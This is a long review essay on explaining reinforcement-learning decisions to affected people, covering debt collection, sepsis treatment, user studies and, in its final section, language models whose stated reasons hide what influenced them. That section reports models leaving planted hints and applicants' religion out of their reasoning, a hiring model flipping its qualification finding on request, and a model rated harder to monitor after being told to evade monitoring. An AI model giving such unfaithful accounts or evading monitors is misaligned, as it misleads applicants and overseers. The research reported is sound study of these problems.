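Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that if a tenth of a copy's explanations are wrong, people can't trust any of them. Her more serious objection is that a copy can match the original's outputs while using completely different information.

Rudin's example is COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It is not known to be reward-trained. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS might be using only factors correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. She suggests calling a model fitted this way a summary of predictions instead of an explanation. A summary may be enough for an auditor who wants to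 know whether a group gets more warrants, but it can't show why.

A reward-trained controller for a simulated power grid shows the same problem. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) copied the controller's neural network into a decision tree with 100 endpoints. The tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3 per cent of test states. However, the network responded mainly to how heavily loaded the power lines were, while the tree mostly checked how the equipment was connected, so engineers who read the tree to understand the network would have misunderstood it.

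Yet the tree controlled the grid better than the network did, keeping it running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 simulated trials, compared with 37 for the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest this is partly because they had not fully trained the network, and they warn against generalising. In one trial, the tree briefly pushed a line more than 20 per cent over its limit. Still, if an operator ran the tree itself, the tree would be the policy, so its fidelity to the network would no longer matter.

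### Making a debt collection policy consistent

An operator can also restrict what the network is allowed to learn. Mark, Chehrazi and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal recovery of unsecured debt via interpretable reinforcement learning*, did this for a system that decides how hard to pursue overdue consumer debts. The state has two parts: the balance owed, w, and the rate at which the collector expects payments to arrive, λ (lambda). The action is a level of effort from 0 to 5, and the reward is the money repaid minus the cost of the effort. They required the policy π to be monotonic, which means that its output moves in only one direction as an input rises:

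If w′ ≤ w, then π(λ, w′) ≤ π(λ, w)

If λ ≤ λ′, then π(λ′, w) ≤ π(λ, w)

The system shouldn't pursue someone harder because she owes less or is more likely to pay. An ordinary neural network can break these rules in unexpected cases. For example, it might pursue a debt of $100 harder than one of $120 because of quirks in its training.

The researchers enforced the rules with a penalty:

H = 0.1 · max(0, ∂π/∂λ) + 0.1 · max(0, −∂π/∂w)

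∂π/∂λ is the rate at which effort changes as λ rises, and ∂π/∂w is the rate at which effort changes as the balance rises. The penalty is zero wherever the policy obeys both rules and grows with the size of a violation. It discourages violations but doesn't make them impossible.

The data came from simulated accounts with balances of up to $200. The researchers trained 50 pairs of networks. The two networks in each pair had the same starting point, and the researchers applied the penalty to one of them.

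| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the policy that obeys the rules | 89.37% | 99.46% |
| Networks that obey them at least 95% of the time | 11 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Networks that obey them at least 99% of the time | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

Mark and colleagues call the amounts collected "quasi-identical" and found no loss of performance from the penalty. This is less surprising given that they chose a problem mathematicians had already solved and took the rules from its economic logic, so the penalty mostly ruled out mistakes. If the best policy for real debtors broke the rules, enforcing them would cost money.

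A debtor could use such a rule to contest a decision by finding someone who owed more, was no more likely to pay and got gentler treatment. She would need the office's help to compare their likelihood of paying, because λ is the collector's own estimate.

The rules don't define how much effort is too much, and they allow the system to put the most pressure on the people least likely to pay. Mark and colleagues suggest that a collector could explain a consistent policy to a court, but they didn't test this. They could draw their whole policy as a map because it had only two inputs. Such a map would be impossible for New York's system, which has about 200 features.

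### Showing selected cases

Another option is to leave the policy unchanged and show people selected examples of what it does. Rachum and colleagues describe two such methods. HIGHLIGHTS picks out sequences in which the choice of action greatly affects the expected reward. ASQ-IT lets a user describe how a sequence should begin and end, then finds recorded examples that fit. A union could use it to search for every case that began with a single missed payment and ended with a levy.

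HIGHLIGHTS has a similar drawback to VIPER's weights. If a levy on a poor family would bring the office only 20 more than a letter, HIGHLIGHTS would rate the case as unimportant and probably leave it out of the summary. ASQ-IT avoids this because the user decides what to look for, but she has to suspect a problem to search for it.

Examples also don't show how common something is. Rachum and colleagues' proposal to express a pattern of behaviour as a number would help here. One version compares the probability of an action in two different states:

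m(π) = π(a | s₁) − π(a | s₂)

An auditor could take 1,000 files, change only the postcode in each, and average the difference in the probability of a warrant. If the average were 0.08, changing the postcode would add eight warrants per hundred debtors. She could do this without a readable policy, as long as she had permission to run the real one.

Rachum and colleagues suggest explaining such a number by adapting existing methods to find which training records increased it, or the smallest change to the policy that would reduce it. They have not built these tools. They also warn that a policy may behave arbitrarily in states it never encounters, so an auditor who invents unrealistic files could measure a pattern that affects nobody.

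### Explaining only the limits

*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) explains a shield rather than the learned policy. The shield is a separate program that blocks actions with too high a risk of harm and lets the policy choose among the rest. For a car on a simulated three-lane motorway, the shield was a table with 232,216 entries, and a single decision tree needed 555 nodes to represent it. The researchers instead used a 57-node tree to sort situations by danger, followed by a separate tree for the type of situation the car was in, averaging about 45 nodes.

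These trees reproduce the shield exactly, so their fidelity does not need to be checked. For example, a tax office's shield could forbid a levy if the debtor has more than a 5 per cent chance of losing her home. Anyone could then read the conditions under which the office may not seize money. However, the office would need a reliable model of who loses their home, and a debtor would still not know why the policy chose a particular action from those the shield allowed.

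### Should high-stakes decisions use only readable models?

Rudin argues that a readable model is enough unless someone finds a case where an opaque one is necessary, and she says she has never met such a case in her work on criminal justice, healthcare, energy and finance. When the data consist of meaningful features, she argues, simple models usually predict about as well as complex ones. A model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, was as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If staff mistype 1 per cent of those entries, about 73 per cent of people will have at least one error in their form, and 130 entries are much harder for a person to check than two.

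Her evidence concerns predictions, whereas a policy also has to plan ahead. The results for reward-trained systems are more mixed:

| Simulated task | Original reward | Readable version's reward | Change | Size of readable version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong* (Bastani and colleagues) | 21 | 21 | none | 769 nodes |
| Running robot (Bastani and colleagues) | 4,189 | 4,014 | −4% | 9,757 nodes |
| Driving a car up a hill (Deproost and colleagues) | 93.7 | 90.8 | −3% | about 6 rules |
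| Landing a spacecraft (Deproost and colleagues) | 161.8 | 154.8 | −4% | about 56 rules |
| Two-legged walking robot (Deproost and colleagues) | 313 | 226 | −28% | about 117 rules |
| Power grid (Dmitruka and Freivalds) | 4,530 | 5,584 | +23% | 199 nodes |

Deproost and colleagues divide the possible states into regions and fit a simple linear rule in each, adding regions where the current rules do badly according to the original network's action values. Their method lost little reward on the easier tasks but more than a quarter of it on the walking robot. The running robot's tree lost only 4 per cent, but it had 9,757 nodes, too many for anyone to read. So Rudin's claim doesn't hold for every task.

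Decisions about debtors are probably more like her examples than like controlling a walking robot. A tax file contains meaningful entries, and an office chooses among a few actions every few weeks. New York's system already sorted debtors into segments using conditions that a person could read. A readable policy is therefore plausible for this kind of work, although New York's developers did not report how much more a neural network would have collected.

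It also matters who bears the loss. If a readable policy collects 4 per cent less, the tax office loses money, but a debtor gains a way to check how the policy treats her. An operator that wants to use an opaque system should at least have to show that a readable one does much worse. For a sepsis patient, though, the reward is her own survival, so she could reasonably prefer an opaque system if it saved more lives.

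## Do the explanations help the people who get them?

Researchers often publish a method for explaining reward-trained systems without testing it on users. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, cite a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning (XRL), only 16 of which included a user study. The results of such studies can depend on what the researchers measured.

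### What counts as understanding?

Suppose the tax office sends the debtor an explanation of her warrant. She might say in a survey that she now understands the warrant, be able to predict what the office will do if she misses another payment, or notice that the warrant is a mistake because the office overlooked her May payment. She could do any one of these without the others, and a clear but false explanation would probably get good survey ratings.

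Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers rely too much on surveys. Ratings show what people think of an explanation, but not whether it does its job, and they may depend on how the researchers phrase the question. For example, Zhang and colleagues tested their causal graphs on people by asking whether they found them useful. Gyevnar and Towers would rather measure what people can do with an explanation, and they suggest several tasks:

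| Task | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the system's next action | Easy to check | May be easy to guess, and reveals little about long-term plans |
| Pick the system's goal from a list | Easy to measure | Researchers have to train a separate system for each goal |
| Say what would have to change for the system to act differently | Easy to check | Finding the smallest change takes a lot of computing |

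None of these tasks directly tests whether a person can tell that a decision is wrong. A debtor might predict every warrant correctly without knowing that hers is based on someone else's bank account.

### Guessing what a system is rewarded for

Towers and colleagues tried the second task with the video game *Ms. Pacman*. They trained four systems to play it, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for staying alive and one for dying as soon as possible. They recruited 100 people online, showed them explanations of a system's behaviour and asked which of the four goals it had. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation. Someone guessing at random would be right 25 per cent of the time.

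| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the system in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing its next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The two explanations that covered the future did best, which fits the case of the warrant and the levy, but only the video clearly beat guessing for all four goals. The forecast mainly helped people recognise the system that earned its reward by dying, because this was the only system whose forecast included negative rewards.

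People's ratings were a poor guide to how much they had learned. They rated the sentence almost as highly as the video, although they did barely better than guessing after reading it. They felt very confident after reading the sentence in just 48 of 400 answers, and only 21 per cent of those were right. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals.

Some participants found the task or the explanations confusing, and the researchers did not check whether participants were still paying attention later in the survey. Clearer explanations might therefore do better. But Towers and colleagues point to two earlier studies, with different tasks, that also found poor performance and high confidence. A debtor could be misled in the same way. She might easily understand "We will issue a warrant because your debt is overdue" without knowing that the office plans to seize her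 wages.

### Predicting the next action

An older experiment provides better evidence that explanations can help. For *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), Madumal, Miller and colleagues recruited 120 online workers to watch video of a reward-trained system playing the strategy game *StarCraft II*. Participants could ask why the system did something or why it didn't do something else. One group received causal explanations, for example that the system built supply depots because having more would help it destroy more enemy units and buildings. A second group received more detailed causal explanations, a third received only the variables that an action was likely to affect, and a fourth received no explanation.

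Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted what the system would do next. A correct answer earned two points and "I don't know" earned one. The group with causal explanations averaged 10.9 points out of 16, and the group with only the video averaged 8.5. If every point came from a correct answer, these averages equal about 5.4 and 4.2 correct predictions out of eight. The more detailed explanations did not produce a statistically significant improvement over the video, so any difference could be due to chance.

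Participants given the causal explanations became better at predicting the system, but their trust in it and their ratings of their own understanding were not significantly higher than with the video alone. The method also requires someone to specify in advance what causes what. That is feasible for a game with known rules, but a tax office would have to know what makes debtors pay.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested saliency maps and reward decomposition, shown as a bar for each type of reward. The 124 participants came from Oregon State University. None were computer science majors or had taken a course on AI, but 78 per cent had played at least ten hours of strategy games. Some saw the maps, some the bars, some both and some neither. At each of 14 points in a simple war game, participants predicted which of four areas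 the system would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation they had been assigned. At the end, they described in their own words how the system made decisions.

People who saw both explanations, reward bars and saliency maps, gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither. Reward bars had a clear effect, while the effect of saliency maps was weaker and could have been due to chance.

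The accuracy of each group's predictions, however, varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group improved over time. At three of the 14 decisions, the people with both explanations did worst and the people with neither did best. Some of those with both tried to consider everything they had seen, while people without explanations could use a simple rule, such as "it attacks the weakest enemy". The group with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten for the other three groups combined. An office that sent the debtor a table of rewards, a list of counterfactuals and a chart of Shapley values might leave her worse informed than if it had sent only one of them.

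Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tested whether two exercises helped people predict a robot's behaviour. The 39 participants learned how two simulated robots moved around a grid to maximise a reward. All of them watched examples and took tests with feedback. One group also had to explain its answers, and another had to correct mistaken examples of the robot's behaviour. Neither exercise significantly improved predictions, either immediately or a day or so later. Narayan sees signs that both exercises helped people remember what they had learned, but only 30 people came back for the second test, and the differences between groups could easily be due to chance.

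In this study, people who reasoned about the robot's rewards and costs also generally predicted its behaviour better than those who tried to imitate earlier examples, although they may simply have been better at the task. In a pilot, participants often rated a test as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. If debtors do the same, an office that surveyed them would find that they prefer explanations that confirm their existing beliefs.

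### Noticing that something is wrong

An early study did ask people to find a faulty system. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) showed 31 students videos of two systems playing *Breakout*. The faulty system relied on hints that the researchers had planted in the image. When the videos had no saliency maps, 68 per cent of the students thought that this system was following the ball. After seeing the same videos with saliency maps, 68 per cent said that it was following the hints. The students generally changed their minds about which system had the more robust strategy.

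This is encouraging, but the fault was visible on the screen, and everyone saw the maps on a second viewing. Atrey and colleagues also found that saliency maps can suggest false explanations.

In Anderson and colleagues' experiment, only eight of the 124 participants mentioned a fault that nobody had planted. The system predicted large penalties for attacking its own side, even when it was about to attack an enemy. It had learned its action values while exploring, when it sometimes hit friendly units at random, and those values still included the penalties for those hits after exploration stopped. All eight participants had seen the reward bars. So reward decomposition can help some people find a mistake in a system's predictions, but most of those who saw the bars didn't report it.

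Both are faults in a system as a whole, but to contest a warrant, the debtor has to show that something went wrong in her own case.

### Doctors and treatment advice

Experiments with doctors come closer to real decisions. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues tested the AI Clinician, the reward-trained system for sepsis treatment, on 86 intensive-care doctors. After four practice cases, each doctor prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for 12 patients described on a screen. Depending on the case, the doctor saw the patient's data alone or together with the doses other doctors had given similar patients, the AI's suggested doses, or the AI's suggested doses and an explanation.

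The suggestion alone shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from what doctors prescribed without help. With an explanation, the shift was 85. The vasopressor dose shifted by the same amount with and without an explanation. Doctors rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who rated them highly were no more likely to follow the explained advice.

The explanation was very limited. It listed the five measurements that best matched the patient to one of the system's 750 states, which showed how the system had classified her but not why it recommended one dose over another. Several doctors commented that the listed measurements made little physiological sense. The study therefore shows that a weak explanation added nothing, and a better one might have had more effect. Because nobody knew the correct dose, the study also measured only how much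 doctors changed their doses. Following the AI more closely could have been good or bad for patients.

A safety test has to include bad advice, as *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) did in a physical simulation of an intensive care unit. Doctors changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials after they saw the AI's suggestion, and some failed to stop unsafe recommendations. Doctors whose first prescription was unusual were not significantly more likely to accept unsafe advice, so an office can't assume that only staff who make unusual decisions need protection from bad recommendations.

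*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these experiments, compared ways of presenting advice to 228 US critical-care doctors, who were given up to six difficult cases each. The system giving the advice ranked treatments by predicted risk of death and is not known to be reward-trained. Five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand, so the researchers could tell good decisions from bad ones.

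| What the doctor saw | Best treatment chosen | If the doctor had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The recommendations in these cases were poor, but doctors who received a single recommendation did much better than they would have by following it. When it was bad, they often chose a similar but better treatment. Several said the advice made them think harder about the patient. But doctors with advice also chose the exact recommended treatment more often than doctors without it, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was bad. No kind of advice led to significantly better decisions than no advice.

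The researchers had expected a list of options to leave doctors more room for their own judgement, but some doctors found the conflicting suggestions frustrating. Doctors who were shown which options to avoid sometimes rejected a good treatment because the system had warned against it.

These doctors could correct bad advice because they had the patient's data and years of training. But the debtor doesn't know what the office usually does with cases like hers, and she may not have seen her own file.

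### Trust without better judgement

Nagendran and colleagues discuss earlier studies of systems that are not known to be reward-trained. In one, people moved further towards an AI's answer when it came with an explanation, whether the explanation was good or poor. In another, explanations did not stop clinicians from following deliberately bad recommendations about psychiatric drugs. People sometimes seem to treat an explanation as a sign that the advice is sound, without checking what the explanation says.

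Explanations did not significantly increase trust in the *StarCraft II* experiment, and they didn't make doctors follow the AI Clinician more closely. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe the effects of explanations on people's reliance and performance as mixed and inconsistent across studies. They watched six intensive-care teams at work and asked 25 doctors to think aloud as they treated difficult sepsis cases. The doctors valued information that was new to them and helped with the part of the decision they were working on. By that standard, an explanation that tells a debtor only how much she owes, which she already knows, is almost worthless, even if the debt was the main reason for the decision.

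### Nobody has asked the debtor

The participants in these experiments were game players, students, online workers and doctors, not the people the decisions were about. A student who misreads a chart about *Ms. Pacman* loses nothing, and a doctor who rejects the AI's advice can prescribe something else. The debtor has to decide whether to pay, appeal or do nothing, perhaps while frightened of losing her wages. We can't tell from these experiments whether fear would make her read more carefully than someone earning £5 for a survey, or make her give up.

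It would be possible to find out. Suppose an office sends warrants to 100 debtors, 20 of them by mistake, and compares three versions of its letter. These figures are invented:

| Letter | Wrong warrants challenged | Correct warrants challenged | Total challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 50 |
| Explanation A | 15 of 20 | 20 of 80 | 35 |
| Explanation B | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 20 |

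Explanation A helps people tell a wrong warrant from a correct one, while Explanation B only discourages everyone from appealing. An office that counted only complaints would prefer B, and debtors might even rate B higher. Researchers would need to know which warrants were wrong, and could find out by having independent officers review all 100 files.

### The case against explanations for affected people

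Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, argue that the problem goes deeper than badly designed explanations. They ask why the law makes officials and judges give reasons at all, and identify four purposes:

1. **Better decisions.** Someone who has to justify a decision will take more care over it.
2. **Due process.** Reasons help the affected person prepare a challenge, and they create a record for whoever reviews the decision.
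3. **Respect for people's agency.** Giving reasons treats the affected person as someone who deserves an answer, and the official as someone who acts for reasons.
4. **Authority.** People are more willing to accept a decision if they have heard reasons for it.

The first purpose depends on a human decision-maker who expects to have to explain herself. A reward-trained system takes no more care in choosing the warrant when another program will later explain the choice. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues also doubt that an automatically generated explanation can show real respect, or that it is a reason in the legal sense. In law, reasons normally include a justification, which shows why the decision was right. "The warrant was worth 1,070 and the letter 390" explains the choice but doesn't justify the office caring only about money.

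They think explanations serve the remaining purpose, authority, very well. They worry that an explanation can therefore persuade people to accept decisions they ought to challenge, especially if a language model writes it to be convincing. They conclude that a right to explanation may sometimes do people more harm than good. The experiments lend this some support, since people can feel confident about a system they have misunderstood.

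One reply is that reinforcement learning still involves human decision-makers, because somebody chooses the reward. A designer who knows that every debtor will receive a table with no column for hardship may think harder about leaving hardship out. This restores some of the first purpose, but only if the explanation reveals the designer's choice, and it affects a general choice made long before any particular warrant.

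The argument about due process is less convincing. Under Huang and Grote's definition, the debtor needs only enough information to show a serious possibility of error. If the office tells her it issued the warrant because she missed her May payment, she can send in the receipt. She doesn't have to understand the policy or predict its next action, so people's poor scores on those tasks don't show that she would fail to contest the warrant. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues are right that such an explanation may not justify the decision, but she can use it to get the decision reviewed.

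The danger of persuasion is real, but withholding explanations would not protect debtors from it. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues suggest looking for alternatives, noting that the law doesn't require jurors to give reasons because their deliberations restrain their judgement in another way. An independent audit could play a similar role for an automated system and would catch problems that no single debtor could see. But an auditor who samples a few hundred files will probably miss one misplaced payment, which the debtor would recognise at once if the office told her what was in its records.

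## Can a reward-trained language model explain its own decision?

The tax office needs a separate program to explain a warrant, but a language model can write its own explanation. An employer that uses one to screen job applications can have it write each rejected applicant a clear paragraph about why she didn't suit the role. The same training shaped both the rejection and the paragraph, and that training doesn't guarantee that the paragraph gives the real cause of the rejection.

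### How developers train language models with rewards

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, describe the usual method. Developers start with a model that already imitates well-written answers. It generates two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. From many such choices, developers train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers so that the scores predict what people prefer:

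P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r is the score. If A scores 3 and B scores 1, there is an 88 per cent chance that a person prefers A. The developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for changing too much from the original model.

A program can score some answers without a human rater, for example by comparing a model's answer to a maths problem with the known solution. Developers often use such rewards to train reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the working can contain anything that leads to that answer.

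The tax office's designer wrote a reward for one task, collecting debts. The employer, by contrast, gives written instructions and a résumé to a general-purpose language model that nobody rewarded for choosing good employees. The model therefore has no action value for rejecting this applicant and no column for her experience. At most, the reward model could provide a score for the text of the rejection.

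### Where language models take part in decisions

Much of the research on people concerns hiring. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) says that roughly 90 per cent of employers "allegedly" use AI tools to filter and rank candidates. Even if that figure is right, it covers AI tools in general and doesn't establish how many employers use a reward-trained language model, or whether a recruiter ever looks at low-ranked applications. The experiments on loans and benefits described below used test cases rather than an operator's live decisions, so they can't establish how common such systems are in those areas.

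A human's part in the decision depends on how the operator sets the system up:

| Arrangement | Who decides | What the model has to explain |
|---|---|---|
| The model ranks applications and a recruiter picks from the top | The recruiter, but only among the people she sees | Its ranking |
| The model accepts or rejects | The model, unless staff review the result | Its own decision |
| Fixed rules decide and the model writes the letter | The rules | Another system's decision |

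*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested the last arrangement with rules on computer access and on US food assistance, public housing and student aid. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the $100,000 limit and owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough for a refusal. A model correctly explained that the family's assets were too high, but if the family reduced them and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

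When several rules applied, 37 per cent of the explanations that fully covered at least one correct reason would have led to another refusal if the person had changed only the facts cited. The strongest models did much better, with 92 to 99 per cent of such explanations citing facts that could reverse the refusal if changed. Asking for every rule behind the refusal also helped weaker models. An agency can catch these failures by running its rules on the changed application, but when the model itself makes the decision, there is no set of rules to compare its explanation with.

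### Why a good reason may not be the real one

Suppose a model rejects an applicant partly because of her religion. Its explanation could cite her religion, or it could say that she lacks management experience. A rater who sees only the text will probably prefer the explanation about experience, and a reward model trained on such ratings will probably score it higher. Training then favours reasons that sound acceptable, whether or not they had anything to do with the decision.

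In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) tested this with small language models. They gave a model maths problems along with solutions that they told it not to use. Having the solution raised its accuracy by 18.1 percentage points, but the share of explanations that acknowledged using it rose by only 1.6 points. They then had the model write 16 answers to each problem and used a reward model to pick the best. Accuracy rose from 75.2 to 93.6 per cent, while acknowledgements fell from 2.7 to 1.7 per cent. Some of the extra accuracy would come from having 16 attempts, but selection by the reward model clearly did not encourage disclosure.

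Another of their tests is closer to decisions about people. The model had to choose a male or female pronoun in sentences about someone with a particular job, and was instructed not to rely on stereotypes. Picking the best of 16 answers raised the share of stereotypical choices from 56.7 to 72.4 per cent, while the share of explanations that acknowledged the job's influence rose only from 23.3 to 30.3 per cent. Ferreira and colleagues reduced misleading explanations by telling the reward model whether the answer changed when they removed the forbidden information, but an ordinary rater doesn't know whether it changed.

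In hiring, a stated reason can also change with the decision. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) gives an example in which someone inside the company asked the model to override a rejection. The model shortlisted the candidate and changed its finding on the required qualifications from "not met" to "met", although the résumé was the same.

### Tests with planted hints

In 2025, Anthropic published a study of whether a model's written reasoning mentions what changed its answer (described in Young, 2026, *Lie to Me*). The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with six types of hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured a certain option. When a hint changed an answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so an applicant shouldn't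 assume that a detailed explanation is complete.

Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, including DeepSeek-R1, using 498 questions and hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Across all the models, 69.7 per cent of the affected answers came with reasoning that acknowledged the hint. The rate depended on the hint:

| Hint | Reasoning that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
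| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's hidden data contain this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent, almost double Anthropic's figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser definition of acknowledgement. Scoring the same answers differently raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent. No single figure can therefore be treated as the honesty rate of a model's reasoning, although every version of the test found omissions.

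An applicant will probably see only the final answer, not the reasoning behind it. In a rougher keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. The gap doesn't prove concealment, because a short answer has less room to mention anything. But an applicant who wants to know what influenced the model should ask for the reasoning too.

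The source of the information matters too. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...*, gave 15 models clues about a user's preferences, such as political views. Some clues were in the user's message, and others were in emails or notes that the model received through a software tool. When an answer followed the preference, the reasoning of all 15 models recorded the decision to do so less often if the clue had come through a tool, and also less often if the model had to infer the preference. In a recruitment system that looks up company emails, a manager's apparent dislike of career breaks could influence a rejection without appearing in the reasoning.

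There is some evidence that reward training helps. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention hints significantly more often than other models, and suggests that rewards based on fixed rules may be the cause. But more capable models aren't necessarily better at explaining themselves. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with its model GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it is harder to detect what Astra is doing from its written reasoning. The finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it doesn't measure how Astra would explain a hiring decision. OpenAI concludes that developers also need auditing methods that don't rely on written reasoning.

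### Tests on applicants and borrowers

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for factors that influence a model's decisions about people but that the model rarely cites, rather than planting an artificial hint in an exam question. The researchers gave seven 2025 models applications for jobs, loans and university places. A program made two versions of each application that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's gender or religion, and compared the decisions. The researchers counted a factor as unmentioned if the reasoning cited it in at most 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

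Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In its reasoning, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in the rejection and as outweighed by good credit in the approval, and it mentioned religion in neither. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

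All the unmentioned gender effects favoured women, and all the unmentioned effects of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues warn that other differences between the applications may have affected which group was favoured. In more realistic hiring tests, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found gaps in interview rates of up to 12 per cent by race and gender, which did not show in the written reasoning either.

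These tests give less support to the idea that reward training makes reasoning more honest. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, which its developers trained with rewards for checked answers, with a similar model trained on examples. In loan decisions, the two had the same number of unmentioned biases, though not the same biases. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details much more often than the other models. A stated bias is easier to challenge than a hidden one, but it can do as much harm.

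### Asking the model what would have changed its decision

An applicant could instead ask the model for a counterfactual explanation of its own decision. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked such explanations by running the changed case through the model. They used simple tasks, such as using a person's age and education to predict whether she earned more than $50,000, so they could test every possible combination of inputs.

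When asked for a change that would reverse the prediction, the models usually gave one that worked but was far larger than necessary. To get a house valued above $1.5 million, the model o3 proposed the largest house in the data, with the most rooms and floors, 46 per cent of the time. When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually proposed one that was too small. On the income task, the share of proposals that worked fell from 97 to 36 per cent.

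A rejected applicant could therefore spend two years gaining experience that makes no difference, or ten years when one would have been enough. The employer can avoid this by running the changed application through the model before giving her the advice.

### Tracing an answer to the preference data

A developer can also look for the training data behind an answer. Liu and colleagues propose a way to do this for models trained on human preferences. They reason that a model tends to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, so they look for the human choices that made the score high.

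The method turns each answer into a list of numbers, its features, taken from inside the reward model. For every human choice, it subtracts the features of the losing answer from those of the winner. It then looks for a mixture of these differences that reproduces the answer it has to explain:

φ(answer) = Σ wᵢ · [ φ(winnerᵢ) − φ(loserᵢ) ]

Here φ stands for the features, and the weights w lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Suppose there are only two features and a rejection letter has the values (0.6, 0.4). If one human choice has the difference (1, 0) and another has (0, 1), their weights are 0.6 and 0.4. If the reward model scores these differences at 2 and 1, the letter scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, and the first choice contributes three quarters of that. In practice, the program starts with the closest human choice and adds others until the mixture fits.

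If no mixture fits exactly, the method explains the nearest features that a mixture can reproduce. It therefore always returns some human choices, even if the real cause is something else, such as text the model learned from before anyone rated its answers.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on small models that wrote dialogue and summaries. They removed the influence of the identified choices from the reward model and trained the language model further. On the requests that had produced bad answers, the new answers won 69 to 81 per cent of comparisons with the old ones. They take this as evidence that the explanations are accurate. The evidence is indirect, because the repair also trains the model on exactly those requests, so the answers might improve even if some of the identified choices contributed little to the bad answers.

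Only someone with the preference data and access to the reward model can use this method. An applicant would learn that a stranger once preferred one answer to another, perhaps on an unrelated subject. It might be more useful to a developer tracking down a bad batch of ratings. *RewardExplainer* (2026) instead describes in words what a reward model favours and tests the description with altered answers. This can reveal a general bias in the rewards, but it can't show why an employer's model rejected a particular person.

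### What an applicant can establish in an appeal

A model's stated reason is still useful to a rejected applicant because she can check it against the facts. If the letter says she has no driving licence and her résumé lists one, she has shown a serious possibility of error, which is enough under Huang and Grote's definition to ask for a review. She can also point out that the reason is irrelevant to the job. But the letter doesn't establish that the supposed lack of a licence caused the rejection, and her religion may have affected the decision even though the letter doesn't mention it.

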